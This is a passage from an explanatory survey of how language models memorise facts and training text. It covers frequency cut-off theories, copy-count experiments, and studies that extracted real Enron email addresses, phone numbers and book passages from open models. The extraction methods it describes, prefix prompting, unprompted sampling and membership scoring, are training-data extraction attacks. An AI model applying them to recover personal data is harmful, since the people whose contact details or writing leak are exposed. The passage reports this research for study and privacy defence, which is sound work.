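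The last assumption is that D grows as a power of the number of parameters P, so that D ∝ P^g. The cut-off rank then grows with model size:

k* ∝ P^(g/(2sb))

A model should therefore recall only the facts ranked above the cut-off. For an exponent s of 1.23, and with b and g both set to 1, k* is proportional to P^0.41, so a model with ten times as many parameters would recall about two and a half times as many facts. But Smith and colleagues also estimate g at about 0.4 from the widths of real models, and with that value the larger model would recall only about 45 per cent more facts.

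The interference term is a rough approximation because 1/√D describes only the typical overlap between two facts. The total interference also depends on how many other facts compete and how strong their signals are.

### A test on scholarly references

To test the theory, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models, including several variants of the same model, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The models produced 8,913 references. SourceVerify, an automated service, checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. The quality score was the product of the two results.

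Smith is a co-founder of SourceVerify, so the other authors handled the comparison with human reviewers. SourceVerify's ratings matched the reviewers' in 94.4 per cent of cases, and it never classified an invented reference as real.

The team could not see the models' training data, so they estimated each topic's frequency from the number of works about it in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. The counts ranged from 8.6 million for "energy" to 32 for "school dropout prevention in rural areas". To predict quality from model size and topic frequency, they replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual S-shaped curve:

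quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

In this formula, P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 0.58 on climate change (1.2 million works) and 0.15 on rural school dropout prevention.

The curve explains 60 per cent of the variation in quality across 16 "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Model size explains 42 per cent by itself, and topic frequency adds another 18. In the fitted formula, a model one-tenth the size needs more than 1,000 times as many works on a topic to reach the same quality. Topic frequency correlated positively with quality in 37 of the 38 models, with a median correlation of 0.55.

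The citation counts of the papers that models recalled correctly are more specific evidence for a moving cut-off. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers presumably mention highly cited papers more often, so the lower median is consistent with larger models recalling items further down the tail. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B listed nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

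The results support the general claim that recall depends on both frequency and model size, but they do not confirm the derivation. The derivation assumes that signal strength is a power of frequency, that the number of dimensions is a power of model size, and that the frequency of a fact is a power of the number of works on its topic. Smith and colleagues say they cannot check these assumptions separately because the data show only their combined effect. They also acknowledge that the theory motivates the S-shaped curve but does not prove it.

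The role of Zipf's law is especially hard to test. The exponent of 1.23 comes from a separate measurement of the frequencies of 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, and the fit does not depend on it. A single exponent also does not describe the whole list, since the exponent rises from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics. As with word frequencies, a single power law is least reliable in the tail, where the theory places the cut-off.

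### Experiments that control frequency

Popular topics differ from obscure ones in more than frequency, so varying frequency directly is a stronger test. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of imaginary people, mixed them with web text and trained models on the mixture. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. A model passed a test if it completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right answer.

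Their theory treats training as a problem of allocating limited space. Storing one more bit about a fact reduces the model's average prediction error in proportion to the fact's frequency. The model could use the same space for general patterns in web text, but the benefit of doing so shrinks as the model grows. A fact is worth storing only if it occurs often enough to beat the alternative. If the model's error on web text falls with its size M as M^(−a), the threshold frequency is

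f* ∝ 1/M^(a + 1)

To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law. They found the group at which each model's accuracy fell below 80 per cent. The frequency at this threshold fell with model size M as M^(−1.15), close to the M^(−1.28) they predicted from the models' performance on web text. They also found thresholds in real models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often facts occur in training data. Within each of three model families, larger models generally had lower thresholds.

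In some of the experiments the threshold was sharp. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30 per cent of its training data, but at 40 per cent its accuracy was about 80 per cent. Removing biographies could also raise accuracy, because each remaining one then appeared more often. With half of the biographies kept, the model answered 37 per cent of the questions correctly and retained its general abilities. With 62.5 per cent kept, accuracy was near zero.

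More training did not solve the problem. A smaller model, with 70 million parameters, learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Together the biographies made up a fifth of its data, so each accounted for less than a millionth of the training text. In this experiment, a large number of exposures could not compensate for a fact's small share of the data.

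*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar limit without competing web text. Models with 44 and 69 million parameters did not reach 95 per cent memorisation of a set of company facts that exceeded their capacity, even after 3,000 passes through the data.

Smith's and Gu's theories both predict a cut-off, but they differ on how fast it moves as models grow. Combined with Zipf's law, Gu's threshold gives a cut-off rank proportional to M^((a + 1)/s), where M is model size. With a at 0.28 and s at 1.23, a model ten times larger would learn roughly ten times as many facts. Smith's formula, with its standard values, gives about two and a half times as many. Predicting the cut-off therefore requires a correct theory of how models store facts as well as the Zipf exponent, and the evidence for either theory is still limited.

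Another experiment helps explain how training produces a cut-off. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted examples of two artificial tasks into the training data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order. When examples were rare, only the larger models learned the tasks. In small models, training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned from one example before the next arrived. Larger models had more capacity and retained more of what they had learned.

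Two items that appear equally often in training data can have different chances of being learned, depending on how they are spaced. Huang and colleagues compared inserting one example in every batch with inserting 100 examples in every hundredth batch. The total was the same, but the models learned less when the gaps were longer.

### Zipf frequencies without a cut-off

Unequal frequencies do not by themselves prevent a model from learning rare facts. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that could memorise every fact in an artificial dataset. In the main experiments, the facts were equally common, and the required width (the number of values the model uses to represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.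 A width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts.

They repeated the experiment with up to 12,480 facts whose frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1. In the largest set, the most common fact appeared 12,480 times as often as the rarest. The required width grew in much the same way as when all facts were equally common.

This result is compatible with the cut-off theories because the training method removed the usual disadvantages of rare facts. Every batch contained the whole dataset, so the model trained on even the rarest fact at every step, up to 40,000 times. It had no time to forget a fact between exposures, and no web text took up capacity. Basareh and colleagues also looked only for models that memorised everything, which by definition have no cut-off. Their result concerns how much a model can hold under ideal conditions. In ordinary training, a rare fact may appear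 only a few times among trillions of other tokens.

The models were also larger than their small widths suggest. Each person, place or relation had its own token, and the table of these tokens held 99 per cent of the parameters in the largest case. Counting all parameters, the models stored about 2.2 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of 2 bits.

### How the theories fit together

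Feldman's theorem puts no limit on storage, and in its simplest version the best learner fits every example. If a learner has room for only some examples, and each takes up the same space, its accuracy falls least if it drops the items with the smallest weight τ_ℓ, which are the singletons, followed by items seen twice. The capacity theories also predict that a model loses the rarest items first, and Feldman's theorem gives the resulting loss of accuracy. In the Zipf example with ten labels, a model with no room for singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than one that fits them all.

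A larger model can therefore improve by memorising more of the tail, but neither theory predicts that it will memorise rare items more readily than common ones. Counts also cannot explain which singletons a model keeps if it has room for only some, because they all have a count of 1. Which ones it keeps must depend on something else, such as how predictable they are or when they appeared in training.

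### Why results on facts may not apply to exact strings

A fact can appear in training text far more often than any single passage that states it. Thousands of documents may mention that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, in hundreds of different wordings, and each can strengthen the model's association between Curie and Warsaw. Yet every 50-token passage that states the fact could appear only once. A model might then recall the fact perfectly but be unable to reproduce any of the passages.

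In their biography experiments, Gu and colleagues shuffled the five sentences each time a biography appeared and chose one of five templates for each sentence. That allows 375,000 versions of each biography, so most of the 3,000 exposures were to different texts. The small model's failure to learn the facts therefore does not show that it would fail to memorise a passage repeated word for word 3,000 times.

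Recalling a birthplace also takes only a few correct tokens, whereas the usual extraction test requires 50 in a row.

Gu's reasoning about limited space could still apply to long strings. Storing one bit of a passage saves one bit each time the passage recurs, whatever its length, so a given model and corpus might have a threshold copy count above which the model memorises a passage. But converting that threshold into a cut-off rank requires the distribution of copy counts, which Zipf's law for words does not predict.

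Models also store some strings that a simple frequency threshold would exclude. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes a 20-million-parameter model trained on more English text than it could store. The model still memorised a few sequences, including a run of Japanese words that it could reproduce in full from a single token.

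## Extraction rates by number of copies in public training corpora

Researchers have also compared extraction rates at different copy counts in finished models whose training text is public, because experiments on facts cannot settle how models memorise exact strings. The rates rise with copy count in nearly every study, but the shape of the rise depends on how the researchers prompt the model and what they count as successful extraction. The researchers do not alter the training data, so the differences in rates also reflect differences in content between common and rare strings.

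### Prefix prompting and the logarithmic curve

A random sample of training text contains very few heavily copied strings. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 50,000 random sequences from the Pile would be too few to measure extraction at high copy counts, so they grouped strings by number of copies and drew 1,000 from each group. Each group's upper limit was about 19 per cent above its lower limit, so one group held strings with 724 to 861 copies. They did this for ten string lengths between 50 and 500 tokens, and tested whether GPT-Neo models reproduced the last 50 tokens of each string when given the rest.

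Between 2 and 900 copies, the extraction rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the copy count f:

extraction rate ≈ a + b log₁₀ f

The constants a and b depend on the model and the prompt. On this curve, going from 10 copies to 100 adds as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000, so each further copy adds less than the one before. With a prompt of 150 tokens, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reproduced 53.6 per cent of the strings that had 100 copies. It only occasionally reproduced strings with a few copies. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports the same diminishing returns for models trained with the usual left-to-right method.

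The curve must flatten before the extraction rate reaches 100 per cent. It starts at two copies, so it does not cover sequences that appear only once.

The test also misses some copying. A common opening can have several continuations in the training text, and the model may produce one that the researchers did not choose. In a separate comparison using sequences repeated 100 times, 15.8 per cent of outputs matched the chosen continuation, but 32.6 per cent matched a passage somewhere in the training data.

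A higher copy count does not always mean a higher rate. Carlini and colleagues also tested T5, a family of Google models that fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it. They deleted 15 per cent of the tokens in each string and counted the string as memorised only if the model restored all of them. After a generous allowance for sampling error in both figures, the rate was at least 6.2 per cent for strings with 138 to 158 copies and less than 5.1 per cent for strings with 159 to 196 copies. The team found that most strings in the 138–158 group consisted mainly of whitespace, which is easy to predict.

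A string's content can also lower its extraction rate. The six-billion-parameter GPT-J failed to reproduce some strings that had thousands of copies in the training data, often because it got an unimportant character wrong.

### Unprompted generation and the cube law

Kandpal and colleagues let models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate text without a prompt and counted how often each 100-character training sequence appeared in the output. They scaled these counts to an output the size of the training data. For comparison, they used a hypothetical model with "perfect memorisation", which only draws passages at random from its training text. On average, it would produce a sequence with ten copies in that text ten times and a sequence with one copy once.

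The real models produced a string with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a singleton. If a tenfold increase in copies gives a thousandfold increase in output, output rises as the cube of the copy count:

regenerations ∝ f³

This is a rough average, but regenerations rose more than proportionally with the number of copies in every model tested, and across different string lengths and sampling methods. Training for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) roughly tripled the number of regenerations at every copy count. All the models regenerated training strings far less often than perfect memorisation would, especially rare strings. About one in 1,000 of the 100-character spans they generated came from the training data.

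Someone without the training data would also have to pick out those spans from the rest of the output, which is easier when the spans have many copies. Kandpal and colleagues tried three scores that compare the probability the model assigns to a text with how predictable the text is in general. At a threshold that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 novel texts, the best score caught up to 60 per cent of the heavily copied strings but only 10 per cent of those that appeared only once.

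### Why the two curves differ

Part of the difference comes from what the two teams counted. Carlini and colleagues counted strings that passed a yes-or-no test, whereas Kandpal and colleagues counted appearances in the output. If a model gives every token of a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.80, greedy decoding reproduces the whole continuation, because no other token can be more likely at any step. Sampling reproduces it about once in 70,000 attempts. If extra copies raise each probability to 0.88, the string still counts as one success under the greedy test, but sampling reproduces it about once in 600 attempts, or 117 times as often.

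The prompt accounts for another part. The probability that a model writes a passage unprompted is a product:

P(passage) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Prefix prompting supplies the opening of a passage, so it tests only how likely the model is to write the rest. Without a prompt, the model has to write the opening too, and every extra copy of the passage is also an extra copy of its opening. In a hypothetical case where ten times as many copies made the opening ten times as likely, and the rest 100 times as likely once the opening was written, the whole passage would become 1,000 times as likely. Kandpal and colleagues did not measure these two factors separately. They had expected a well-calibrated model to write a string twice as often if it had twice as many copies, and they left the question of why the rise was steeper to later work.

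### An illustrative calculation

The two curves give very different answers about how much of the reproduced text is rare. The numbers in this calculation are illustrative and do not come from a fit to any model. It uses the count spectrum that Zipf's law gives when the exponent is 1, and a logarithmic curve with round constants:

share of distinct strings with f copies = 1/(f(f + 1))

extraction rate = 0.01 + 0.15 log₁₀ f

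Multiplying the share of distinct strings that have f copies by their extraction rate gives the share of all distinct strings that have f copies and are extractable. For singletons this is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5 per cent. For strings with two copies it is 1/6 × 0.055, or about 0.9 per cent. The following table sums these products over ranges of f.

| Copies | Share of distinct strings | Average extraction rate | Extractable, as share of all distinct strings | Share of extractable strings |
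|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.50% | 8% |
| 2–9 | 40% | 8.5% | 3.40% | 55% |
| 10–99 | 9% | 20.7% | 1.86% | 30% |
| 100 or more | 1% | 37.5% | 0.37% | 6% |

A string with at least 100 copies is on average nearly 40 times as likely to be extractable as a string that appears only once. But there are so few of these highly duplicated strings that they make up only 6 per cent of all extractable strings.

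For unprompted output, replace the extraction rate with the cube law. The contribution of all strings with f copies is then proportional to

f³ × 1/(f(f + 1)) = f²/(f + 1) ≈ f

There are about 100 times fewer strings with 1,000 copies than with 100, but together they produce about ten times as much output. The total keeps growing as higher counts enter the sum, so the cube law has to stop somewhere. A natural upper limit is perfect memorisation, since beyond it the model would write a string more often than the training text contains it. If a singleton appears c times on average in an output the size of the training data, a string with f copies appears c × f³ times. This reaches f when

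f = 1/√c

If c is one in a million, the cube law has to stop at 1,000 copies. Among strings with up to 1,000 copies, those with at least 100 supply 99 per cent of the reproduced text, and those with only one supply about one part in a million. If the law stops at 100 copies instead, the share from single-copy strings rises to one in 10,000. The actual curve may well depart from the cube law before 1,000 copies, because the models that Kandpal and colleagues tested stayed far below perfect memorisation.

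This calculation assumes that half of distinct strings are singletons, which is too few for long strings. In C4, about 93 per cent of tokens lie outside any repeated 50-token string. If 95 per cent of distinct strings were singletons and the rest kept the same proportions among themselves, every group with two or more copies would shrink to a tenth of its size. Extractable singletons would then make up 0.95 per cent of all distinct strings (0.95 × 0.01), and extractable strings with more copies would make up 0.56 per cent. Singletons would therefore account for 63 per cent of extractable strings instead of 8 per cent. Under the cube law up to 1,000 copies, they would still supply only about one part in 50,000 of unprompted output.

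Because there are so many singletons, whether the frequency tail predicts what prefix prompting can extract depends mainly on their extraction rate. If that rate is 0.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, their share of extractable strings falls from 63 to 25 per cent. The logarithmic curve does not give the rate for singletons, because Carlini and colleagues measured only strings with two or more copies, but two studies from 2026 include singletons.

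### Email addresses and phone numbers

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tried to recover real contact details from seven models trained on the Pile, which includes emails from the energy company Enron. The models were versions of Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J with 70 million to 6 billion parameters. The team prompted them with a blank email header, a sentence such as "please send an email to", or the first twelve words of a real training email. They used three random seeds for each model and prompt type, which gave 63 runs of 5,000 outputs each. They counted an address or phone number as recovered if it appeared in at least one run.

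| Copies in the Pile | Email addresses recovered | Rate | Phone numbers recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 | 0.2% | 8 of 564 | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 | 0.3% | 135 of 8,566 | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 | 0.3% | 64 of 4,323 | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 | 0.7% | 245 of 8,238 | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 | 2.5% | 264 of 4,146 | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 | 26.9% | 375 of 1,425 | 26.3% |

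The extraction rate for email addresses barely changes up to 13 copies and then climbs steeply. It does not follow a logarithmic curve, which would rise as much between 1 and 10 copies as between 10 and 100. Addresses with 14 or more copies make up 20 per cent of the total but 83 per cent of those recovered.

Only 3 of the 1,843 recovered addresses appear just once in the corpus, partly because such addresses make up 2 per cent of the total. Zipf's law implies that 50 per cent of items would appear once. An address in an email signature recurs in every message its owner sends and in every reply that quotes one, so its copy count reflects how people use email.

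The low rates at the top of the table may include lucky guesses. Many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model that knows the pattern and a common name can sometimes produce a real address without having memorised it. With the "please send an email to" prompts, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 distinct address-like strings per run, of which only 27 were real Enron addresses from its training data. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that following a pattern could explain some matches, but they did not test a matched control, such as real Enron addresses missing from the Pile, which would have shown how often guessing succeeds.

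An address is also much shorter than the strings in a 50-token test, and its copies can appear in many different contexts. Fifty copies might come from fifty emails that each occur only once. This may be why the models did not need a real email as a prompt. GPT-J wrote an average of 374 real addresses per run after a blank header and 413 after the opening words of real emails. The table pools all the models and prompts, so it gives the chance that an address leaked in at least one of 315,000 outputs. The rate for one model in one run would be lower.

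### Three models searched against their full training text

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared prompted and unprompted copying in the same models. They built searchable indexes of the training text of three open models:

- Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed English text.
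- DFM Decoder, a version of Comma that its developers trained further, mostly on a Danish corpus called Dynaword.
- OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma 3, a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens.

The prefix test used 1,000 training documents from each corpus. The model was prompted with the first 50 tokens of each document, and ten continuations were sampled. The table gives the share of continuations whose first 50 tokens matched the original, grouped by how often the full 100-token passage occurs in the corpus. The number of passages tested is in brackets.

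| Model and corpus | 1 copy | 2–9 copies | 10 or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100% (2) |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

Each model's extraction rate is highest for passages with ten or more copies. Comma's rates, like those for email addresses, change little at low counts and then jump sharply, although its top group has only 26 passages. Comma reproduced passages with ten or more copies nearly half the time, but OLMo 3, which has more than four times as many parameters, did so less than 3 per cent of the time. Estimating an extraction rate from a copy count therefore requires measurements on the model in question.

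One possible reason is that a model can train on a string more times than the string appears in the corpus. Comma's developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens drawn from a dataset of 464 billion, so on average it trained on each passage more than four times. It probably encountered even singletons in the Common Pile several times during training.

These results also provide the missing singleton rates, which range from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent. Multiplying each rate by the number of passages gives the number of successful extractions at each copy count. For Comma, singletons account for about 39 per cent of these extractions and passages with ten or more copies for about 59 per cent. For DFM Decoder on Dynaword, singletons account for more than half. Singletons contribute this much despite rates below 1 per cent because they make up about 94 per cent of the sampled passages in both corpora.

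Only 86 of the 1,000 passages sampled from Dolma 3 occur once, so these singletons account for only about 1 per cent of the successful extractions from OLMo 3. Barmina and colleagues found that copies in Dolma 3 are often in adjacent, nearly identical documents. As in the illustrative calculation, singletons' share of the corpus strongly affects their share of the extractable text.

### Copy counts of the reproduced text

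Barmina and colleagues also searched each full output, of up to 256 tokens, for text from anywhere in the training corpus. Without a prompt, 17.7 per cent of Comma's outputs and 41.4 per cent of OLMo 3's contained a training passage of at least 50 tokens. With prefix prompts, the figures were 13.6 per cent for Comma and 9.0 per cent for OLMo 3. When the prompts were ordinary sentences written by volunteers, less than 1 per cent of any model's outputs contained such a passage.

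Earlier studies found much less copying in unprompted output than under prefix prompting, but they mostly tested whether the model completed a particular passage. Barmina and colleagues counted any long match. Even when they prompted with a prefix, most matches came from documents other than the prefix's source. Comma reproduced the true continuation in only 2.15 per cent of outputs, while 13.6 per cent contained some long match.

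The team then counted how often the first 50 tokens of each output's longest match occur in the corpus.

| Model and corpus | Prompt | 1 copy | 2–9 copies | 10–99 copies | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | None | 18% | 24% | 18% | 40% |
| Comma, Common Pile | Prefix | 19% | 24% | 17% | 40% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | None | 20% | 51% | 23% | 6% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | Prefix | 22% | 48% | 22% | 8% |
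| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | None | 0% | 39% | 30% | 31% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | Prefix | 1% | 28% | 24% | 46% |

Passages with ten or more copies make up 2.6 per cent of the sampled training passages but 58 per cent of the long matches in Comma's unprompted output. This agrees with the general finding that models are more likely to reproduce duplicated text.

The cube law, however, does not fit these results. It implies that singletons should be almost absent from unprompted output, but they make up nearly a fifth of the long matches from Comma and from DFM Decoder on Dynaword. The distributions with and without a prompt are also almost the same in those two models, whereas the illustrative calculation gives very different ones. Most matches after a prefix came from other documents, so the prefix test in this study may have partly measured what the models would generate without a prompt.

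Near-copies could explain many of the singletons. Licences and code each made up about half of the longest unprompted matches from Comma that the team inspected, with some overlap. DFM Decoder's longest matches from Dynaword were formulaic notices of sales, auctions and rentals in 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. If a licence appears 10,000 times with a different name in each version, a 50-token stretch that includes the name may have a copy count of 1, even though the model was trained on nearly the same words thousands of times. The exact count then understates the model's exposure and does not establish that the model memorised that particular version.

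The sampling method probably also matters. Barmina and colleagues used a setting that favours likely tokens, and Kandpal and colleagues had found that such settings increase copying. The newer models are also at least four times larger than any Kandpal and colleagues tested. The cube law may therefore describe small models from around 2022 better than current ones.

### Books and popularity

The training text of most widely used models is secret, so outsiders cannot count copies. Some researchers use popularity as a substitute, assuming that a famous book appears on the web in more editions, excerpts and quotations. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, used Llama 3 70B models to reconstruct nearly all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens. They had much less success with some other books. Extraction rates correlated with popularity, which they took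 as a likely sign of duplication.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied the probabilistic version of the test to books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They examined 50 books in detail and later extended the work to 200. The largest models had not memorised most of the books, but a few popular ones were clear exceptions. The table shows the share of the first Harry Potter novel and of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who is suing Meta, that the model would reproduce with at least 50 per cent probability when prompted with the preceding text.

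| Model | Harry Potter | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.26% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 4.40% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.08% | 0.26% |

Duplication is a plausible explanation for the gap in Llama 3.1 70B, but the study cannot confirm it without copy counts. The comparison with Pythia also shows that popularity alone does not make a book more extractable. Pythia's training data included Books3, yet the model could reproduce slightly less of Harry Potter than of *Sandman Slim*. The Pile may have had few extra copies of Harry Potter, or Pythia may have been too small to retain the book.

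Exact counts for sentences from famous novels suggest that popularity is a poor substitute for copy count. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted how often 747 sentences from the middle of six classics appeared in two corpora, the Pile and the training data of OLMo 2. The rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15, where 1 would mean that both corpora ranked the sentences identically. One sentence from *Moby-Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo 2's data and about 10 times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 and 14 times, respectively. Fame cannot explain these differences, because each book is equally famous whichever corpus is searched.

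Nik Khah then tested whether the copy counts affected how predictable the sentences were to the models. The score measures how often a training sentence was more predictable to a model than a control, usually a training sentence with one word changed. It does not measure extraction. Guessing would score 0.5. OLMo 2 1B scored 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999, showing no sign of a rise with more copies. It scored 0.83 for twelve famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies.

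Even the scores slightly above 0.5 may not reflect memorisation. The model preferred the author's original word to the substitute by about the same margin whether the sentence had one copy or 100, which suggests that the original was the better word.

The two corpora also make it possible to compare how well two models predict the same sentence. If copies matter, the model whose training data contains more copies of the sentence should predict it better. Nik Khah tested this with OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, looking only at sentences from the same book. The effect was in the expected direction but explained less than 1 per cent of the variation.

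This seems hard to reconcile with the large jump above ten copies that Barmina and colleagues found in Comma. But Nik Khah used short sentences with no preceding text, and Carlini and colleagues found that they could extract far more memorised text with long prompts. The material also differs, since the most copied passages in the Common Pile are often licences and code, not sentences from novels.

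Above 1,000 copies, the effects of fame and duplication become hard to separate, even with exact counts. Lines such as the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* are common in both corpora, and people misquote, parody and discuss them in many texts that an exact search does not find. A model could learn such a line from exact copies, from these variations or from both.

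## Experiments that add or remove copies

Heavily copied strings differ from rare ones in content, so counts from a finished corpus cannot show that copying causes memorisation. Carlini and colleagues found that the strings GPT-Neo models of every size could reproduce were mostly either unusual texts, such as code snippets, or heavily copied ones, such as open-source licences.

A difference in content alone could produce the entire rise in extraction rates. Suppose that a model can complete 30 per cent of licences and 1 per cent of sentences from novels, however many copies each has. If licences make up 90 per cent of the strings with 1,000 copies and 10 per cent of those with two, and the rest are sentences from novels, the extraction rate will be about 27 per cent for the first group and 4 per cent for the second, even though the number of copies has no effect.

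Researchers can rule out differences in content as the explanation by setting the copy counts themselves. If they decide at random which passages to insert once and which to insert 64 times, the two groups will have similar content on average, so a clear difference in extraction must come from the number of copies. They can also remove duplicates from a corpus and train a second model on what is left.

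### Canaries and the exposure score

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, tested small neural networks with canaries, which are sequences with a fixed format and a random part. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a network of about 600,000 parameters to predict the next character. They then compared the sentence's probability with that of versions containing other nine-digit numbers. The inserted number was the most probable, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs by one digit.

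Their exposure score turns the canary's rank into a measure of memorisation:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A canary that ranks first among a billion candidates has an exposure of 29.9, the maximum for that set. One that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of 19.9. Each additional point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying candidates in order of probability. The maximum depends on the number of candidates, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out, so scores based on different sets are not directly comparable. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) interprets an exposure of 0 as no memorisation, but a canary the model had never seen would have a random rank and an average exposure of about 1.4.

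Exposure can detect memorisation that is too weak for extraction, but the small network also reproduced memorised text. Carlini, Liu and colleagues added one made-up sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to the same financial news. When they gave the network the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, it completed the number. The network was much smaller than its training data, so it could not have stored all of it. However, training on such a small dataset usually takes several passes, so the network was probably trained on the inserted sentence several times.

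Another test compared two sets of training settings that gave a word-level model almost identical accuracy. Nine copies of a canary were enough for extraction with one set, but the model memorised the canary far less with the other. Even in this early work, the number of copies needed for extraction depended on how the model was trained.

Random digits, however, differ from most text because a model cannot predict them from grammar or subject matter, and an attacker has to recover only a few characters. To learn how many copies of a paragraph are needed before it can be extracted, researchers have to insert paragraphs into the training data.

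### New passages in the Pythia models

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from news articles, Wikipedia, scientific papers, novels and computer code. All came from documents published after the Pile's cut-off date, and none shared a string of more than 50 characters with it. The team continued training Pythia models on the Pile from checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. At regular intervals they replaced one training example with a test passage. They also trained a control model from the same checkpoint without the passages.

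They then prompted each model with extracts of 8 to 64 tokens from a passage and recorded the longest stretch that it continued exactly.

A single exposure had little effect. After training on a passage once, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could continue it for only about 12 tokens on average, even at its best point in the next 200 training steps. These runs used batches of 128 examples, where a batch is the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Memorisation fell as batches grew, presumably because each passage had less influence on the adjustment. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024 and adjusted the parameters about half as strongly, so a single exposure probably produced even less memorisation there.

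To choose realistic rates of repetition for the main experiments, the team measured how often 16-token extracts from strings memorised by Pythia occur in a deduplicated version of the Pile. For the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, the median extract occurred about once in 25,000 training examples, or roughly 3,900 times in the whole corpus. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the median was about once in 110,000 examples, or 880 times. These natural counts don't separate the effects of content and copying, but they show that the larger model memorised less common strings.

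The team started from checkpoints at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps and inserted each passage once every 50,000 or 10,000 examples. They tested the 160-million-parameter model after a passage had appeared 40 times and a 2.8-billion-parameter model after 20.

Models that started from later checkpoints memorised longer stretches. A later checkpoint is already better at predicting text, so it has less to learn about a new passage. Training settings do not explain the difference, because they were the same for every checkpoint of a given model. The control model, which had never trained on the memorised passages, could also predict about a quarter of their tokens. Verbatim memorisation therefore seems to combine stored details with ordinary prediction.

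The larger model memorised more than the smaller one after half as many appearances. This comparison is less controlled, because the team trained the larger model in batches of 40 and the smaller one in batches of 128, and their single-exposure test had shown that smaller batches increase memorisation. The larger model's settings also specified weaker adjustments, which would have reduced memorisation.

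Huang, Yang and Potts also inserted a shuffled version of every passage, with the same tokens in random order. The models usually memorised shorter stretches of the shuffled passages, although the 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception when training started from the 10,000-step checkpoint. The gap narrowed when the passages appeared more often. Shuffling changed how well the model could predict each token from the ones before it, but it didn't change word frequency or copy count, so neither of those can explain the difference.

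### Corpus size and timing

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models from scratch with and without inserted text. Their main experiment has eight models, one for each combination of size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), amount of training text (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and whether text was inserted. The insertions include passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and exam questions. For most of these datasets, the team randomly assigned each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They also removed 7,540 documents from the original corpus because they matched inserted items and would have made the copy counts wrong.

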